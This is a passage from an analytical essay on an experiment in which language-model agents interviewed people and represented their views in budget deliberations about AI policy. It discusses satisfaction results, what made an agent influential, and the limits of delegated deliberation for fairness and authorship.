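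In the main experiment, 746 Americans helped to divide a budget among four priorities on some AI issue. There were six issues: biological research, cybersecurity, deepfakes, the economy, education and privacy. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, using as little data as possible, and paying people for their data. Each participant went through three processes in random order:

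- In *direct discussion*, she joined a text chat with four AI agents playing invented people.
- With *pluralistic agents*, an agent interviewed her and then spoke for her in the chat.
- With a *single AI*, one system interviewed her, read four mock interviews with invented people and wrote the budget alone.

The agent was an ordinary language model with detailed instructions. It asked how the person would divide the money, then asked two follow-up questions. In the chat it had to present her views as hers and never attribute to her a view she had not expressed. If someone refuted one of her reasons, it could argue for a different position only if it presented that position as a prediction of what she would think. It could not accept or reject a proposal for her. Another AI, the Policy Writer, revised the budget as the discussion went on.

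The instruction about refuted reasons amounts to moderate idealization, because the agent starts from the person's own reasons. But the agent had only three answers and a short survey. If a participant wanted strict limits on surveillance because she thought the police were reading her messages, and another agent showed that they were not, her agent would have to guess whether she had other reasons.

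### How well the agents represented people

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they would not have said. This was the main check on the agents' accuracy, but it is a weak one here, because a person who can confirm that an agent repeated her opinion cannot easily confirm a prediction about how she would have responded to an argument she never had to answer. To test such predictions, researchers could have the same person and her agent discuss the same issue separately and compare their final opinions. Anthis and colleagues drew the issue for each process at random and report no such comparison.

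They mostly measured how people felt about the processes. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. According to the paper's summary, the agents recovered 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the questionnaire after each process, but the agents closed about 58 per cent of the gap in the head-to-head comparison and about 40 per cent in ratings during the process. They did better on fairness, where sending an agent did not differ significantly from taking part in person.

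Participants also changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. Some of that change would presumably occur if people simply answered twice, as happened in the control groups of the Deliberative Polls. The difference is statistically significant but small, so watching their agent argue may change people's minds nearly as much as arguing themselves.

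These results don't show what a real public would decide through agents, because each discussion included only one real person and the other members were invented. "Direct discussion" was also a conversation with machines, so the study has nothing like a mini-public to compare the agents with. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people instead, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to sending an agent.

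### What gave an agent influence

Anthis and colleagues also ran thousands of discussions without any real people. A language model wrote life stories for 368 invented Americans, and agents interviewed and represented them. The researchers measured influence by comparing the budget an invented person wanted with the one the group produced:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

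If she wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

In 6,000 discussions among agents built on Google's Gemini models, the average similarity between the invented people and their own groups' budgets was 75.0. When the researchers compared the same people with budgets from groups they had not belonged to, it was 68.8. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised similarity by about 6 points. Telling the agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 raised it by about 3.4 points, and telling it to be as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible raised it by about 3.1. Agents that spoke last in each round scored 1.75 points higher than those that spoke first. Arguing step by step with evidence made no detectable difference compared with making simple emotional appeals.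 A parallel experiment with models from five companies showed the same pattern.

These results cast doubt on the hope that agents will be moved by what Habermas called the unforced force of the better argument. But dividing a budget is largely a matter of priorities, so evidence may have had little to settle, and an agent told to sound analytical doesn't necessarily argue well. Still, long-windedness and stubbornness are among the faults that moderators of human groups try to control, and here a user could produce them in an agent with one line of text. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence than the others, and those built on Mistral's model had less, so people who could afford a better agent might get better outcomes.

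When the agents wrote rules instead of budgets, they agreed too readily. All 1,000 discussions about how swarms of AI agents should behave ended at the earliest permitted round. The researchers turned to budgets because they needed some disagreement to study. Of the 1,000 sets of rules, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action, and only 35 protected an agent that reported a problem. The agreement on human approval may reflect what nearly everyone would want, but it may also come from the language models, since the same few models invented the people, represented them and wrote the rules. Earlier research that Anthis and colleagues cite found that agents with assigned political positions drift toward the model's own leanings as a debate goes on.

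### Conditions that simulation can meet

Simulation deals best with the shortage of time. An AI agent could read every submission the British Columbia assembly received and start deliberating that afternoon. Organizers could also run the same discussion a thousand times with different briefings, speaking orders and opponents. This would be a far better test of Rawls's stability condition than convening a second jury. They could give every agent the same number of words and hide each speaker's sex and accent. The statistical model has the separate advantage of drawing on people who have followed politics for years.

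The agents in the main experiment got hardly any of this. They heard no witnesses and had only three rounds of messages, most of which were supposed to be 5 to 15 words long. If five agents followed these instructions, their discussion would contain fewer than 300 words, apart from the drafts of the budget. This is a difference of degree, and longer discussions with witnesses would be easy to add, but the current results are evidence only about very short discussions.

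An agent has no first-hand knowledge of the interests at stake, and more reading would not supply it. It has only what the person told it, and people often don't know which of their experiences matter until someone else's remark brings one to mind. A nurse who talks to an agent about AI in medicine may never mention the night the alarms failed, though she would have raised it at once if another member had called such systems reliable. A longer interview would help, as would letting the agent ask her follow-up questions. Critics can make a similar complaint about the statistical model, since a quiz doesn't measure what people learn from being poor or suffering racism. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the model preserves this knowledge because it holds income and race constant. But this works only if informed people with low incomes have had the same experiences as uninformed ones. A graduate student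 and a man who has been out of work for ten years may report the same income, and the student is likely to do better on the quiz.

Authorship is harder to restore. When a juror changes her mind, she can say what changed it, and the new opinion is hers to defend or give up. A woman in group A who opposes the approval rule learns from the regression only that 60 per cent of informed people like her support it. That gives her no reason to support it, and she cannot tell from it whether she would be among them. An agent can offer her reasons, but she did not arrive at them. One participant wrote of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

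Both participants objected to the process after it had ended. Anthis and colleagues sensibly forbade agents to accept or reject proposals for the people they represented, but the Policy Writer could finish the budget without anyone's acceptance. Organizers could add a final stage in which each person reads the result and the main arguments, and can veto the result, send her agent back or take over herself. The more seriously people took that stage, the more time it would require, and the process would start to resemble an ordinary mini-public with very good preparation. The researchers also want agents to be able to discuss confidential information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. The final stage would rule out that use, because a person who may not see the evidence cannot tell whether her agent was right to change its position.
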